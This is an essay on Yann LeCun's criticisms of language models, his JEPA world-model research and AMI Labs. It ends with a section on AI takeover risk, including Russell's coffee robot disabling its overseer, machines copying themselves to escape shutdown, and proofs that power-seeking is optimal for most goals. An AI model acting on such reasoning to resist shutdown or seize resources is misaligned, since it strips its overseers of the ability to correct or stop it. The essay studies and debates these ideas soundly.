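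In METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 20, 2026), the models did much worse on work that requires judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI and that its staff found none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. LeCun's worry about errors is more plausible for work like this, because the model has no program that can detect an error in a philosophical judgment.

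### A child's eyes and the internet's text

LeCun's argument about data compares the text a language model is trained on with what a four-year-old has seen. He gave one version of the calculation on the Lex Fridman Podcast in March 2024 (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*), and another in September 2026, in a computer vision conference keynote that the Chinese technology site Leiphone transcribed.

| | March 2024 | September 2026 |
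|---|---|---|
| Training text | 10 trillion tokens × 2 bytes = 2 × 10^13 bytes | 30 trillion tokens × 2 to 3 bytes, or about 10^14 bytes |
| Child's vision | 20 million bytes per second for 16,000 waking hours, or about 10^15 bytes | 2 million nerve fibers × 1 byte per second, or about 10^14 bytes |
| Vision compared with text | About 50 to 1 | About 1 to 1 |

The 2026 transcript gives the child's waking time as 60,000 hours, which must be a mistake, since four years contain only about 35,000 hours. Using the 2024 figure of 16,000 hours gives 1.15 × 10^14 bytes, which matches his total.

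The ratio fell mostly because LeCun cut his estimate of what the eyes send to the brain by a factor of ten, and partly because models now train on more text. *Highlights from Lex Fridman's interview of Yann LeCun* had already mentioned an estimate ten times lower than his original, and suggested that the useful information was probably far less than that.

LeCun concluded from both versions that text alone contains too little information for human-level intelligence. The first version gave that conclusion some support, but the second, in which the totals are equal, supports only an argument about how efficiently models learn. In a debate with Adam Brown of Google DeepMind, which The Decoder reported, LeCun said that a child learns about gravity and the permanence of objects within months, while language models struggle with basic physical tasks. If the child learns more from about as many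 bytes, the fault may be in how the models learn.

Bytes are also a poor measure of what anyone can learn. At LeCun's newer rate, a baby who looks at a ceiling for an hour takes in 7.2 billion bytes, nearly all of them repeats. A page of a physics textbook is perhaps 3,000 bytes and can contain a law that took people centuries to find. Fridman similarly objected that language is already highly compressed. A child born blind gets none of the visual bytes but still develops normal intelligence, mainly through touch, hearing and movement.

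LeCun replied to Fridman that intelligence needs some grounding in an environment, though a simulated one might do, and that most of what people know never passes through language. That seems a better argument than the byte count. People write down what they think others don't know, so text may contain little of what every toddler learns, such as what happens when a full cup tips. But it is an argument against training on text alone, and developers now train models on images as well.

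LeCun has since tried to show this by experiment. According to Cadot (2026), in *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve*, he and Randall Balestriero claim in a study posted on October 29, 2026 that a small model with suitable data forms a better picture of the world than a language model 660 times its size. If the result holds up, it would be better evidence than any count of bytes, because it compares what the two systems learned.

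### The abilities he finds missing

On Fridman's podcast, LeCun said intelligent systems need to understand the physical world, remember things persistently, reason, and plan. He said language models could do none of these things, or could do them only in a very primitive way.

LeCun used his own bilingualism to illustrate his claim that language models don't plan their answers. When he thinks about mathematics, his thoughts are much the same whether he will express them in French or English, so he must plan an answer before choosing the words. A language model, he said, just produces "one word after the other", like a distracted person who answers without thinking.

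Brown replied in their debate that a simple training goal does not imply a simple mechanism. Evolution selects for little more than leaving offspring, yet it produced brains. A network that has to predict text well may likewise develop complicated internal machinery. Brown pointed to signs of internal pathways for mathematics that nobody programmed, and to models that solved Olympiad problems absent from their training data. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic found evidence even closer to LeCun's example. Their model Claude 3.5 Haiku picked a rhyming word before it wrote the line leading up to it, and used some of the same internal features to represent an idea in English, French and Chinese.

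By September 2026, LeCun was making a narrower claim about reasoning. According to Leiphone's transcript, he said that a network does no reasoning while generating a single token, and that developers make up for this with "chain of thought", in which the model writes many more tokens than the answer needs. That describes the method fairly, but a model that needs intermediate steps may still be able to reason, just as a person who needs paper to multiply two six-digit numbers can still multiply.

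His complaint about memory has held up better. Developers still normally freeze a model once training ends, which is why GPT-5 scored zero for memory storage on Hendrycks's tests.

### Cars, dishwashers and cats

LeCun is most confident when he argues about the physical world. "Existing systems don't understand the world as well as a housecat," he said at Columbia in 2024, as Currin reported. In his 2026 keynote he described a cat that gets onto a tall cabinet by bouncing off the wall and the furniture. He said engineers can build a robot with that kind of body but can't make it clever enough to do this by itself.

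He repeated two other favorite examples in Seoul on October 12, 2026, as Nam (2026) reported in *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model*. He said that a 10-year-old can clear a table and fill the dishwasher without any training, and no robot can do this. He also said that there are no "level five" self-driving cars, although a teenager learns to drive in a few hours of practice.

The levels come from a standard industry scale. A level 4 car drives itself within a limited area or set of conditions, while a level 5 car can go anywhere a person could drive. Waymo, a sister company of Google, has run level 4 taxis with nobody at the wheel since 2020. LeCun is right that nobody has reached level 5, but a car can be very useful without it. In his example, he also confuses how fast a system learns with how widely it can drive.

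LeCun told the Columbia audience that existing self-driving cars "cheat". In the 2026 keynote he said that the best of them depend heavily on built-in engineering, including explicit models of the world, and that companies such as Wayve, which try to make the car learn everything from data, have not yet succeeded. Developers already have billions of hours of recordings, so more data of the same kind may not be enough. Kim (2026), in *얀 르쿤 "차세대 AI는 실세계 이해해야"*, reports that LeCun made the same point about robots when he spoke in Seoul, saying that imitating huge numbers of examples does not make them reliable enough.

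This is good evidence that physical skill is hard to learn by imitation. It is weaker evidence about language models, because most of these cars and robots are not language models, and a robot can also fail because its hands or sense of touch are poor. LeCun's claim also depends on the word "untrained". The robotics company Figure showed a humanoid robot loading a dishwasher in 2025, after training it on that kind of work. His claim still holds, but only for doing a chore in an unfamiliar kitchen at the first attempt.

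### His record

LeCun has made many statements about what language models can't do, and some are specific enough to check.

In an earlier interview with Fridman, in 2022, LeCun argued that no language model would ever learn that an object on a table moves with the table when someone pushes it, because no text explains this. Within about a year, ChatGPT could answer such questions. The interview was on the internet by then, so a correct answer to that exact example proves little, but models also handle variations that nobody had written down.

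The table's March 2024 quotations come from the Fridman podcast. The undated one comes from LeCun's slides for a seminar at New York University, which the marketing news site PPC Land reported on. The April 2026 one comes from a lecture described in Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026).

| Date | Statement about language models | How it looks in December 2026 |
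|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | "They can't really reason" | Wrong about current models, which score above 90% on ARC-AGI-2 and prove new theorems |
| March 2024 | "they certainly can't plan" | Wrong for software and games; still open for physical tasks |
| March 2024 | "They don't really have persistent memory" | Still largely right about the models themselves |
| March 2024 | "they can't learn to drive in 20 hours" | Still right |
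| Undated | "They cannot be made factual, non-toxic, etc." | He now says that fine-tuning can prevent dangerous answers |
| April 2026 | "completely helpless when it comes to the physical world" | Too strong, though no robot does household chores untaught |

LeCun's statements from March 2024 were more reasonable at the time than they look now. GPT-4, then one of the best models, scored zero for on-the-spot reasoning on Hendrycks's tests. But LeCun was wrong to think that reasoning and planning were out of reach for this kind of system. Six months after the interview, OpenAI released its first reasoning model, which still generated one token at a time.

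LeCun's predictions have therefore been poor for tasks that involve only symbols and much better for tasks that need a body or memory. This is a reason to discount his next prediction about what a model can't do on a computer, but not his doubts about robots.

### The exception for mathematics and software

LeCun acknowledged part of this record in Seoul. *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"* (Park, 2026) reports him as saying that present AI only replays the knowledge humanity has accumulated, except in mathematics and software development. *Yann LeCun sees Korea edge in AI's shift to physical world* (Jo, 2026) also reports that he granted that AI can prove theorems. He said this five weeks before the Riemann proof was announced, so he did not invent the exception to explain that result away.

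His explanation, according to Nam, is that language models excel at predictable sequences, such as code and mathematics, while most information in the real world is far less predictable than language. But mathematics can't be predictable in the ordinary sense of the word, because the proof of a conjecture from 1859 took 167 years to find.

He probably means, more technically, that symbols are easier to predict than images, even when the right symbols are very hard to find. A model can assign a probability to every token in its vocabulary because the list is finite, but nobody knows how to do the same for every possible next frame of a video. But a contract or a tax return is also a sequence of symbols, so the exception would have to cover most office work as well.

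The evidence better fits Newsroom America's explanation, which attributes the recent gains in coding and mathematics to reinforcement learning, a method that is hard to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. A model tries many solutions, a program checks them, and training makes the successful kinds of attempt more likely. A proof checker or software tests can check a solution in seconds.

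METR's philosophical arguments help distinguish the two explanations. The arguments are ordinary text, so models should score them well if only symbols mattered, but the models did worse than people. Philosophy has no automatic way to check an answer. Astra's success at the ARC-AGI-3 games also suggests that being able to check results matters. The games are neither mathematics nor software development, and they give a player little chance to rely on stored knowledge, but each game shows clearly whether a move worked.

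If what language models can learn depends on whether their answers can be checked, LeCun draws the boundary in the wrong place. Robots might learn some physical skills by the same method, because a realistic enough simulator can detect whether a robot dropped a plate. Some purely verbal work, such as choosing a promising research direction, might stay difficult for a long time.

### Whether today's systems are what he criticized

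In 2024, LeCun described language models as systems that learned by predicting missing words and answered without thinking. He called the methods for adding vision to them "basically hacks". The leading systems of December 2026 still generate tokens one at a time, but they also learn by trial and reward (reinforcement learning), reason at length before answering, take images as input, and use tools such as web browsers and proof checkers. LeCun does not always acknowledge these changes. According to Leiphone's transcript, he said in September 2026 that the only way to train agents is still to have them imitate huge amounts of data, which leaves out reinforcement learning.

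His best defense is that he said predicting the next word would not be enough, and developers did have to add other kinds of training, room for reasoning, and outside tools. In the May 2025 interview he rejected "just scaling up", and nobody got from GPT-4 to Astra by scaling alone. He can also point out that most agents still can't reliably predict what their actions will do. He told the audience at Brown University that acting without such predictions was "a very bad way to produce an action".

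But LeCun went further than saying that something was missing. In the 2023 thread he wrote that the solution would require giving up autoregressive generation, and in the 2026 keynote he told researchers to stop working on language models. Developers instead kept the autoregressive network and added to it, and the result was good enough to prove the Riemann hypothesis. A researcher who had followed his advice in 2023 would have missed most of the progress since. Some of the additions gave models part of what he had asked for. In the ARC games, for example, Astra wrote symbolic world models for itself.

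LeCun may still be right that this approach will fail at physical work or at learning a job over months. A fair test would be whether a robot could clear the table in a house it had never seen. If a language model with cameras and more training in simulation could control that robot, most of his case would be wrong. He expects the task to require a system that learns to predict the consequences of its actions without predicting every word or pixel, and his company is trying to build one.

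## LeCun's alternative: world models and AMI Labs

LeCun wants to build machines around a world model, an internal model that predicts how a situation will change, including in response to the machine's own actions. He described the design in a 2022 position paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, more than three years before he founded AMI Labs. Jiang (2026), in *追逐通用人工智能，世界模型多头并进*, traces the idea to the psychologist Kenneth Craik, who proposed in 1943 that people carry a small model of reality in their minds and use it to try out actions before taking them.

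The paper's abstract, which Benzon posted on the forum LessWrong, opens with the question of how machines could learn as efficiently as humans and animals. In *A Path Towards Human-Level AI*, a set of lecture slides from the same spring, LeCun (2022) charted what babies learn in their first 14 months. Babies learn much of this by watching, and he wanted machines to do the same.

### Six modules and one decision

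The design has six parts.

| Module | What it does | When a robot has to move a cup |
|---|---|---|
| Configurator | Sets up the other modules for the task | Makes the cup and its destination the things that matter |
| Perception | Estimates the current state of the world | Turns the camera image into a summary of the arm, cup and table |
| World model | Predicts what will happen next | Predicts where the cup will be if the arm swings left |
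| Cost | Scores how bad a state is | Gives a higher cost the farther the cup is from its destination |
| Actor | Searches for actions that lead to low costs | Tries out possible arm movements |
| Short-term memory | Stores past and predicted states with their costs | Keeps the cup's position when the arm blocks the view |

The cost module has a fixed part, which developers build in, and a part that learns to predict future costs. LeCun relies on the fixed part to keep the machine safe.

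To move the cup, the robot would go through these steps:

1. It encodes the camera image, and also encodes a picture of the cup at its destination, which serves as the goal.
2. The actor draws many possible sequences of arm movements at random.
3. The world model predicts the state after the first movement of each sequence, uses that prediction to predict the state after the second, and so on.
4. The cost module scores each sequence by how far its predicted end state is from the goal.
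5. The actor keeps the best sequences, draws new ones similar to them, and repeats this several times.
6. The robot carries out only the first movement of the winning sequence, takes a new picture, and starts again.

Because the robot looks again after every movement, it can correct for a cup that slips. Engineers have used this kind of repeated planning to control industrial plants since the 1970s, usually with hand-written equations. LeCun would have the machine learn the world model from video instead.

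He left open how the configurator would learn to divide a complex task into smaller goals, and that gap has mattered a great deal in the experiments.

### Predicting representations instead of pixels

Most of what changes in a video is irrelevant to a robot. A model that predicts every pixel of a windy garden has to guess the position of each leaf, which nobody can predict. LeCun's joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) instead predicts a representation, a list of numbers that summarizes the image, and training can make that summary omit the leaves. Litman (2026) notes in *The Annotated JEPA* that text doesn't have this problem in the same way.

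During training, developers hide part of a video. One encoder (a network that turns its input into a representation) processes the visible part, and a second encoder processes the video with the hidden part included. A predictor then tries to work out the second representation from the first:

loss = ‖P(E(x), location) − E′(y)‖

- **x** is the visible part, and **y** is the full video.
- **E** and **E′** are the two encoders.
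- **P** is the predictor, which also receives the location of the hidden part.
- **‖ ‖** is the size of the difference between two lists of numbers.

Training adjusts the networks to reduce the loss. For a robot, developers use the current frame as x and the next frame as y, and they replace the location with the robot's movement.

This loss has a perfect but useless solution. If both encoders turn every input into (0, 0), the predictor can always output (0, 0), and the loss is zero. Researchers call this collapse. A robot with such a model could not distinguish a cup on the table from a cup on the floor, so every plan would get the same score. Predicting pixels has the advantage that a model can't minimize its loss this way, because it has to reproduce the actual video.

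### Ways to prevent collapse

One common remedy is to make the second encoder a slow copy of the first. After each training step, its internal numbers move slightly toward the first encoder's, but training never adjusts them directly to reduce the loss. This makes it harder for the two encoders to drift together toward an easy answer. The remedy works in practice, but Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues note in *LeWorldModel* (2026) that the theoretical understanding of why is limited.

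*Rethinking JEPA* (2025), which came partly out of an internship at Apple, describes a simpler method in which developers train one encoder, freeze it, and use its representations as targets for a new model. The frozen targets can't collapse to a constant, but the new model may not learn information that the frozen encoder leaves out.

Randall Balestriero and LeCun replaced these methods with a penalty called SIGReg in *LeJEPA* (2025). If each representation is a point in space, SIGReg requires the points to form a round cloud that is densest in the middle, which statisticians call an isotropic Gaussian distribution. Maes and colleagues, including LeCun, use it to train a small world model:

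loss = prediction error + λ × average of T(Z·u) over M random directions u

- **Z** is a batch of representations, each with 192 numbers.
- **Z·u** gives the position of every point along the direction u.
- **T** measures how far these positions are from a bell curve.
- **λ** sets the weight of the penalty. Maes and colleagues use λ = 0.1 and M = 1,024.

If the encoder has collapsed, all the points coincide, so their positions form a single spike in every direction and T is large. If all the points lie on one line, their positions may have the right bell curve along that line but still form a spike at right angles to it, so SIGReg checks many directions. A theorem guarantees that a cloud with the right bell curve in every direction has the right shape overall.

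Balestriero and LeCun proved that this shape minimizes the worst-case error on later tasks, and tested the method on more than 60 network designs. In *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be*, Das and Chaudhari (2026) found that SIGReg does not reach its target in practice and argued that the target is too strict. They criticize this particular penalty rather than JEPA, and their looser version matched LeJEPA's accuracy on a standard image test with 4.7 times fewer passes through the data.

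*H-JEPA* (Zhang, Terver and colleagues, 2026), which LeCun also co-wrote, describes a more serious problem. Zhang and colleagues trained a model on robot videos in which the room changes from one clip to the next. An encoder can give each room its own code and ignore the robot. The predictions are still excellent because the room stays the same within a clip, and the codes of many rooms can form the cloud that SIGReg requires. Plans made with such a model scored zero. The researchers fixed this by also training the model to infer from two consecutive representations what the robot had done between them.

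This weakens the windy-garden argument for JEPA, because learning what is predictable is not the same as learning what matters. Dropping the leaves helps because they are both unpredictable and irrelevant. But walls are predictable and usually irrelevant, while a robot's arm is harder to predict and essential.

### V-JEPA 2 on a robot arm

LeCun was still at Meta when he and his co-authors tested the design on physical robots in *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025). They first trained an encoder on more than a million hours of internet video. They then froze it and trained a new predictor on less than 62 hours of video of a robot arm and records of its movements. The recordings included failed attempts, and nobody marked which attempts had succeeded.

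The researchers tested the resulting system, V-JEPA 2-AC, in two laboratories that were not in the training data. They gave it goals as pictures and ran ten trials of each task in each laboratory. They compared it with Octo, a robot model that learns by imitating demonstrations.

| Task | V-JEPA 2-AC | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Move the empty arm to a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
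| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Move while holding a cup | 75% | 15% |
| Move while holding a box | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 65% | 10% |

Octo had trained on more than a million robot recordings before the researchers adapted it to the same data, while V-JEPA 2-AC used about 23,000. This is good evidence for LeCun's view that watching video can replace much of a robot's practice. But each task had only twenty trials, and the arm placed a box more often than it grasped one, even though it has to grasp a box before placing it. The two sets of trials probably weren't equally hard.

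V-JEPA 2-AC also did better than Cosmos, Nvidia's video-generating model, which failed every trial of picking up and placing an object. Cosmos took four minutes to choose each movement, compared with 16 seconds for V-JEPA 2-AC. But Nvidia had mentioned this kind of planning only as a possible future use, and Meta's researchers adapted Cosmos themselves, so a version built for planning might do better.

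V-JEPA 2-AC still needed a lot of help. To have it move a cup, the researchers gave it pictures to use as goals, showing the arm grasping the cup, the cup near its destination, and the final position. It switched from one goal to the next after a fixed number of movements. The researchers had in effect done the configurator's job. They also had to try several camera positions to find one that worked. Even with this help, the 18 planned movements would take nearly five minutes to compute.

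Assran and colleagues say they did not plan further ahead because the number of possible action sequences grows exponentially with their length and because prediction errors accumulate, as LeCun says they do in language models. New camera images help only after the robot has begun to act.

The encoder was also limited in predicting human actions. When a kitchen video stopped one second before someone began an action, the encoder's top five predictions included the right action about 40 percent of the time, up from the previous record of about 28 percent. Its accuracy was lower when predicting more than a second ahead.

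### Planning further ahead in 2026

LeWorldModel, the small model from Maes and colleagues, has 15 million parameters (adjustable internal numbers), and a single graphics chip can train it in a few hours. It plans in under a second and did well on several short simulated tasks, such as pushing a T-shaped block into place. Its prediction error, a measure of surprise, was larger when an object suddenly jumped to a new place than when it changed color.

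In *LeMario*, Bai (2026) rebuilt this model and trained it on the video game Super Mario Bros. The rebuilt model predicted the next few frames well and could steer Mario to a nearby goal, but it could not reliably get him over the first major obstacle.

Bai's experience shows that good predictions are not enough to find a good plan. Zhang and colleagues found one reason in a simulated maze. The distance between a state's representation and the goal's was nearly the same for all states far from the goal, so the planner could not use it to measure progress. *Recursive Self-Models for Efficient and Long-Horizon JEPA Planning* (He, Hu and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which this kind of planning failed on distant goals even with a perfect simulator, so better predictions alone would not have helped.

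H-JEPA plans at several levels, as LeCun proposed in 2022. Its top level takes long steps and keeps only slowly changing facts, such as where a four-legged robot is in a maze. The lower levels work out how to reach each point along the way, down to the leg movements. With three levels, success in the maze rose from 18 to 73 percent. But on a block-pushing task, a third level made performance much worse, probably because the recordings were too short to train it.

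A higher level can also choose goals that the lower level cannot reach. In an example from He and colleagues, a robot keeps pulling at a drawer that a cup is blocking. Their system, RS-JEPA, learns from its own attempts where the lower level ends up, so it moves the cup first. *LeWAM* (Fu, Siebert and colleagues, 2026) takes another approach and trains one network to make predictions and to suggest sensible actions, which narrows the search.

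| System | Test | Comparison system | New system |
|---|---|---|---|
| H-JEPA | Simulated maze | 18% | 73% |
| LeWAM | Ten simulated tasks | 50.9% | 93.5% |
| LeWAM | Simulated goals 100 steps away | 10.9% | 46.2% |
| LeWAM | Three tasks on a physical robot | 38.9% | 33.3% |
| HWM, an earlier system with several levels | Physical robot, pick and place | 0% | 70% |

The gains in simulation are large, but mostly over other JEPA systems. On the physical robot, LeWAM acted without planning and did slightly worse than Diffusion Policy, an established method that imitates demonstrations. The 70 percent that He and colleagues report for HWM is better evidence that planning at several levels works outside a simulator. Zhang and colleagues tested H-JEPA on recordings from real robots, but have not yet used it to control one.

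RS-JEPA succeeded in 50.7 percent of attempts on LIBERO-Long, a set of simulated household tasks with several steps, such as putting two groceries in a basket. It had a budget of about 10,000 practice episodes for each set of tasks. OpenVLA-OFT had reached about 94 percent on the same set in 2025 by imitating demonstrations. That robot controller is built on a language model, the technology LeCun wants to replace. Even so, JEPA systems may need less robot data in unfamiliar places, as V-JEPA 2-AC did.

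All these systems are far from human level. They mostly move one or two objects, after training on similar scenes or with goals that people chose, and none has cleared a table in an unfamiliar house.

### AMI Labs

LeCun left Meta in late 2025 after about 12 years, according to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026). He became executive chairman of AMI Labs and chose Alexandre LeBrun, founder of the health technology company Nabla, as chief executive. According to Fortune (2025), the company aims to build AI with abilities that LeCun says language models lack, including an understanding of physics, persistent memory and planning.

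On March 10, 2026, the Paris company AMI Labs announced that it had raised $1.03 billion, well above the target of roughly $586 million that Fortune had reported. Bloomberg Government's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026) put its value at $3.5 billion before the investment, which implies about $4.5 billion afterward. Jeff Bezos's investment office was one of the lead investors, and Nvidia and Samsung also invested, according to SiliconANGLE's *Yann LeCun’s new startup AMI Labs raises $1.03B to train world models* (2026).

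AMI has published research, including H-JEPA, but has not announced a product. In September, Michael Rabbat, its vice president of world models, said the company was in a "research and building phase", according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), a summary of a TechCrunch report. AMI has used partnerships to explore manufacturing, biomedicine and software for doctors.

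Investors have good reason to value LeCun's record, but their money is not evidence that the design works. The published models are also poor evidence of what AMI could build with a billion dollars, because many of them are tiny. V-JEPA 2 gives some idea of how much scale might help. Enlarging its encoder from 300 million to a billion parameters raised average accuracy on six recognition tests by 1.5 percentage points, and using 11 times as many videos added one point. Those gains are useful but modest, and they do not show how scale would affect planning.

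### World models that generate video

Google DeepMind also builds world models, but its best-known ones generate video. Danijar Hafner, Wilson Yan and Timothy Lillicrap trained Dreamer 4 on recordings of people playing the game Minecraft. It learned to predict how the game responds to a player's actions, and an agent then practiced in this simulated version of the game, receiving rewards for completing tasks. When the researchers put the agent in the real game, where it had never practiced, it obtained diamonds in fewer than 1 percent of attempts. Obtaining them takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions.

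That is a far longer task than the 100-step goals on which LeWAM succeeded less than half the time. The comparison isn't quite fair, because Dreamer 4 had rewards to guide it, while most JEPA planners receive only a picture of the goal. Dreamer 4's result is still strong evidence that a useful world model can also generate images.

DeepMind's Genie models create worlds that a user can explore. Genie 3, released in 2025, generates a world from a written description and keeps it consistent for a few minutes. Genie simulates worlds and does not choose actions, but developers can train agents in the worlds it creates. People can also watch its predictions and notice errors, such as a wall disappearing, which is much harder when a prediction is a list of 192 numbers.

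*World Models* (2026), a survey, describes JEPA as a shift from "generative" to "predictive" learning, but the difference is less sharp in practice. Dreamer 4 also compresses each frame and predicts in the compressed form, though its developers require that form to keep enough detail to rebuild the picture. This takes computing power but prevents collapse. The slow results with Cosmos suggest LeCun may be right that it takes too much for a robot that has to plan quickly, but researchers have not yet compared equally large systems built for the same job.

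### World models inside language models

A language model may also learn a world model without anyone designing one. Kenneth Li and colleagues tested this in 2022 with the board game Othello. They trained a small network, with the same basic design as GPT, only on lists of moves, without giving it the board or the rules. It learned to suggest legal moves almost every time, and the researchers could read the position of the pieces from its internal activity. When they altered that activity to represent a different position, the network suggested moves that were legal in the new position, so it was using its internal representation of the board to choose moves.

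A 2024 study of taxi routes in New York found a much less reliable model. Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained networks on turn-by-turn directions. The networks gave valid routes nearly every time, but accuracy fell to 67 percent when the researchers closed 1 percent of the streets. The map they reconstructed from one network's answers included streets that don't exist.

Networks trained on random routes through Manhattan learned a more accurate map than those trained on efficient routes, probably because they saw more of the possible turns. All of them learned by predicting the next step, so this training method can't be the whole explanation for the inaccurate maps. This counts against LeCun's view that the method is the main problem, although learning a street map is still far from understanding physical events, such as a cup tipping over.

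Melanie Mitchell, who also considers AGI ill-defined, has similar doubts about the term "world model". She says in Jiang's article that it has come to stand for everything current AI lacks, and that researchers don't agree on what a world model should include. People now use the term for an internal Othello board, a playable video and the JEPA predictor in a robot arm. The taxi study suggests that changing something in a system's environment and checking whether its predictions and plans are still good is a better test than whether it is called a world model.

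Mitchell also doubts that anyone knows whether an internal model of physical reality would produce the flexible intelligence that researchers want. LeCun assumes in his design that such a model would provide the foundation for that intelligence. The JEPA experiments have not tested this assumption, because a robot could get very good at moving cups and still be unable to learn accounting.

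## Would a highly intelligent machine seek power?

A machine that plans better than people do might plan to stop them from switching it off. LeCun thinks people who fear this confuse intelligence with the urge to dominate, which humans have because they evolved. His critics answer that a machine could seek power without such an urge, because staying switched on and having more resources would help with almost any task. The two sides argued about this publicly in autumn 2019, in the comments under one of LeCun's Facebook posts.

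Words such as "seek" and "want" are shorthand in this debate. Bengio, in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (2026), compares them to the way people talk about a plant seeking the sun. After trial-and-error training, a system acts as though the rewarded results were its goals, and the argument doesn't depend on the system feeling anything.

### Four premises

Most people who fear a takeover by machines rely on four premises:

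1. **Ability does not determine goals.** A machine could be extremely capable and have almost any goal.
2. **Goals are hard to specify.** The goal a machine ends up with may differ from the one its developers intended.
3. **Most goals reward survival and resources.** A machine can rarely achieve its goal after someone switches it off, and it can usually achieve more with extra money, computers or influence.
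4. **A much more capable agent would probably win.** If such a machine came into conflict with people, they could not stop it.

Together, these imply that a very capable machine with a slightly wrong goal could take control from people permanently.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the first premise the orthogonality thesis. His best-known example is a superintelligent machine whose only goal is to make paper clips. It might understand that its developers wanted just a few boxes, but understanding this would not change its goal.

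The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued for the third premise in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). Unless its designers took special care, he wrote, a chess-playing robot would resist being turned off, break into other machines to copy itself, and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety. It would also resist changes to its goal, because it would win fewer games if it no longer aimed to win at chess. Bostrom used the term "instrumental convergence" for the general idea that agents with very different final goals would share subgoals such as staying in operation and gaining resources.

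Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute defend the whole argument in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that goals are hard to specify because developers grow modern AI instead of designing it. Training adjusts billions of numbers until a system behaves well, and nobody can read the system's goals from those numbers. They compare training to evolution, which selected people for leaving descendants but produced people who invented contraception.

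They use chess to explain why the machine would win. A beginner can't predict a top chess program's moves, but can safely predict that it will win. They also argue that people would get only one attempt, because nobody could correct a mistake in a machine that had already taken over. They want a worldwide halt to the development of superintelligence.

The comparison with evolution shows that selecting for one thing can produce a desire for something else. But developers, unlike evolution, can test for the result they want and change the training if they don't get it. How much this helps depends on whether a test can reveal a system's goals or only how it behaves during the test.

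### The article and the coffee robot

LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued the opposite in *Don’t Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, September 26, 2019). They wrote that intelligence is a means of reaching goals and does not supply them. Intelligence helped our ancestors gain social rank, so people tend to associate it with dominance, but it no more creates a drive to dominate "than horns do". Orangutans are very intelligent, but they mostly live alone, and the females do not seek dominance. Female elephants cooperate without a clear hierarchy. LeCun and Zador concluded that seeking dominance has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence. Machines did not go through natural selection, so they did not need to evolve a survival instinct.

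This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that intelligence produces ambition, though the same reasoning implies that intelligence does not make a machine kind. The reply does not answer Omohundro or Bostrom, who also hold that intelligence does not determine goals.

When LeCun shared the article on Facebook, a reader named Elliot Olds quickly raised this problem, according to the transcript in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. Olds imagined a machine whose goal was to make as much money as possible on the stock market. It would resist being shut down because that would end its earnings.

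Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, who wrote the standard AI textbook with Peter Norvig, then gave an example he called "a simple mathematical observation". In it, a robot gets a reward only for fetching coffee. A human might switch the robot off on the way, and the robot has a button that switches off the human.

Suppose delivering the coffee is worth 1, failing is worth 0, and the human has a 1 percent chance of switching the robot off. The robot's expected reward is 0.99 if it leaves the button alone and 1 if it presses it. Pressing the button is therefore the best policy, even though nobody gave the robot hatred, ambition or a survival instinct.

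Bengio asked LeCun to respond, and LeCun gave five replies:

1. Once the robot has delivered the coffee, it has no more reason to protect itself, and people can turn it off.
2. Only an unbelievably stupid designer would give a superintelligent machine an open-ended objective without safeguards.
3. A competent designer would also include a way to add new terms to the objective later.
4. Physics limits any machine, and its size and needs make it vulnerable to attack, just as a virus can kill a person.
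5. A second machine, built only to neutralize the first, would win if it had similar computing power.

His first reply works for tasks that end, but not for open-ended ones such as making money on the stock market. Even the coffee robot might press the button before it delivers the coffee. His fourth reply is convincing for a robot with one body but less so for software. As Bengio later told the World Economic Forum, people could not simply switch off an AI that had copied itself onto many computers. The copies would still need suitable hardware, and the largest models need a lot of it.

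Zador questioned whether switching off the human was the best solution, arguing that in reality attacking people is risky because they may retaliate. If an attack had a 5 percent chance of failing and ending the robot's mission, the robot's expected value would be 0.95 if it attacked and 0.99 if it left the human alone, so it would not attack. Zador was right that Russell's example shows only that the danger is possible, not that it is likely. But a stronger robot, whose attacks fail once in a thousand times, would have an expected value of 0.999 from attacking, so it would attack. Retaliation deters only machines that people can hurt, so Zador's reply depends on rejecting the fourth premise.

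He added that an all-powerful robot could protect itself in countless other ways, such as putting a force field around its off switch. Russell answered that he also wants to avoid a robot that nobody can switch off.

LeCun argued that instrumental subgoals are much weaker than built-in drives, since otherwise orangutans would try to dominate each other. But an orangutan that lives alone would gain little from dominating others. LeCun also relied on such subgoals later in the discussion, when he said laws control people by giving them a reason not to steal. If that reason is strong enough to stop a thief, instrumental subgoals can't always be weak.

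### How many goals favor staying on

Russell picked his robot's single goal to make his point. In *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019), Alexander Turner and colleagues studied how common such goals are. They proved their results for a large class of decision problems, but a very small problem is enough to show the idea.

A machine can shut down, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose among three others. Its reward depends only on which outcome it reaches. Since its goal is unknown, we can assign the rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4 to the four outcomes at random. There are 24 ways to do this. Shutting down earns the highest reward in six of them, and staying on is best in the other 18, or three-quarters.

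The exact numbers don't matter as long as each outcome has the same chance of getting the highest reward. If staying on leads to n outcomes, it is best in n/(n + 1) of cases:

| Outcomes the machine can reach by staying on | Share of random goals for which staying on is best |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 75% |
| 9 | 90% |
| 99 | 99% |

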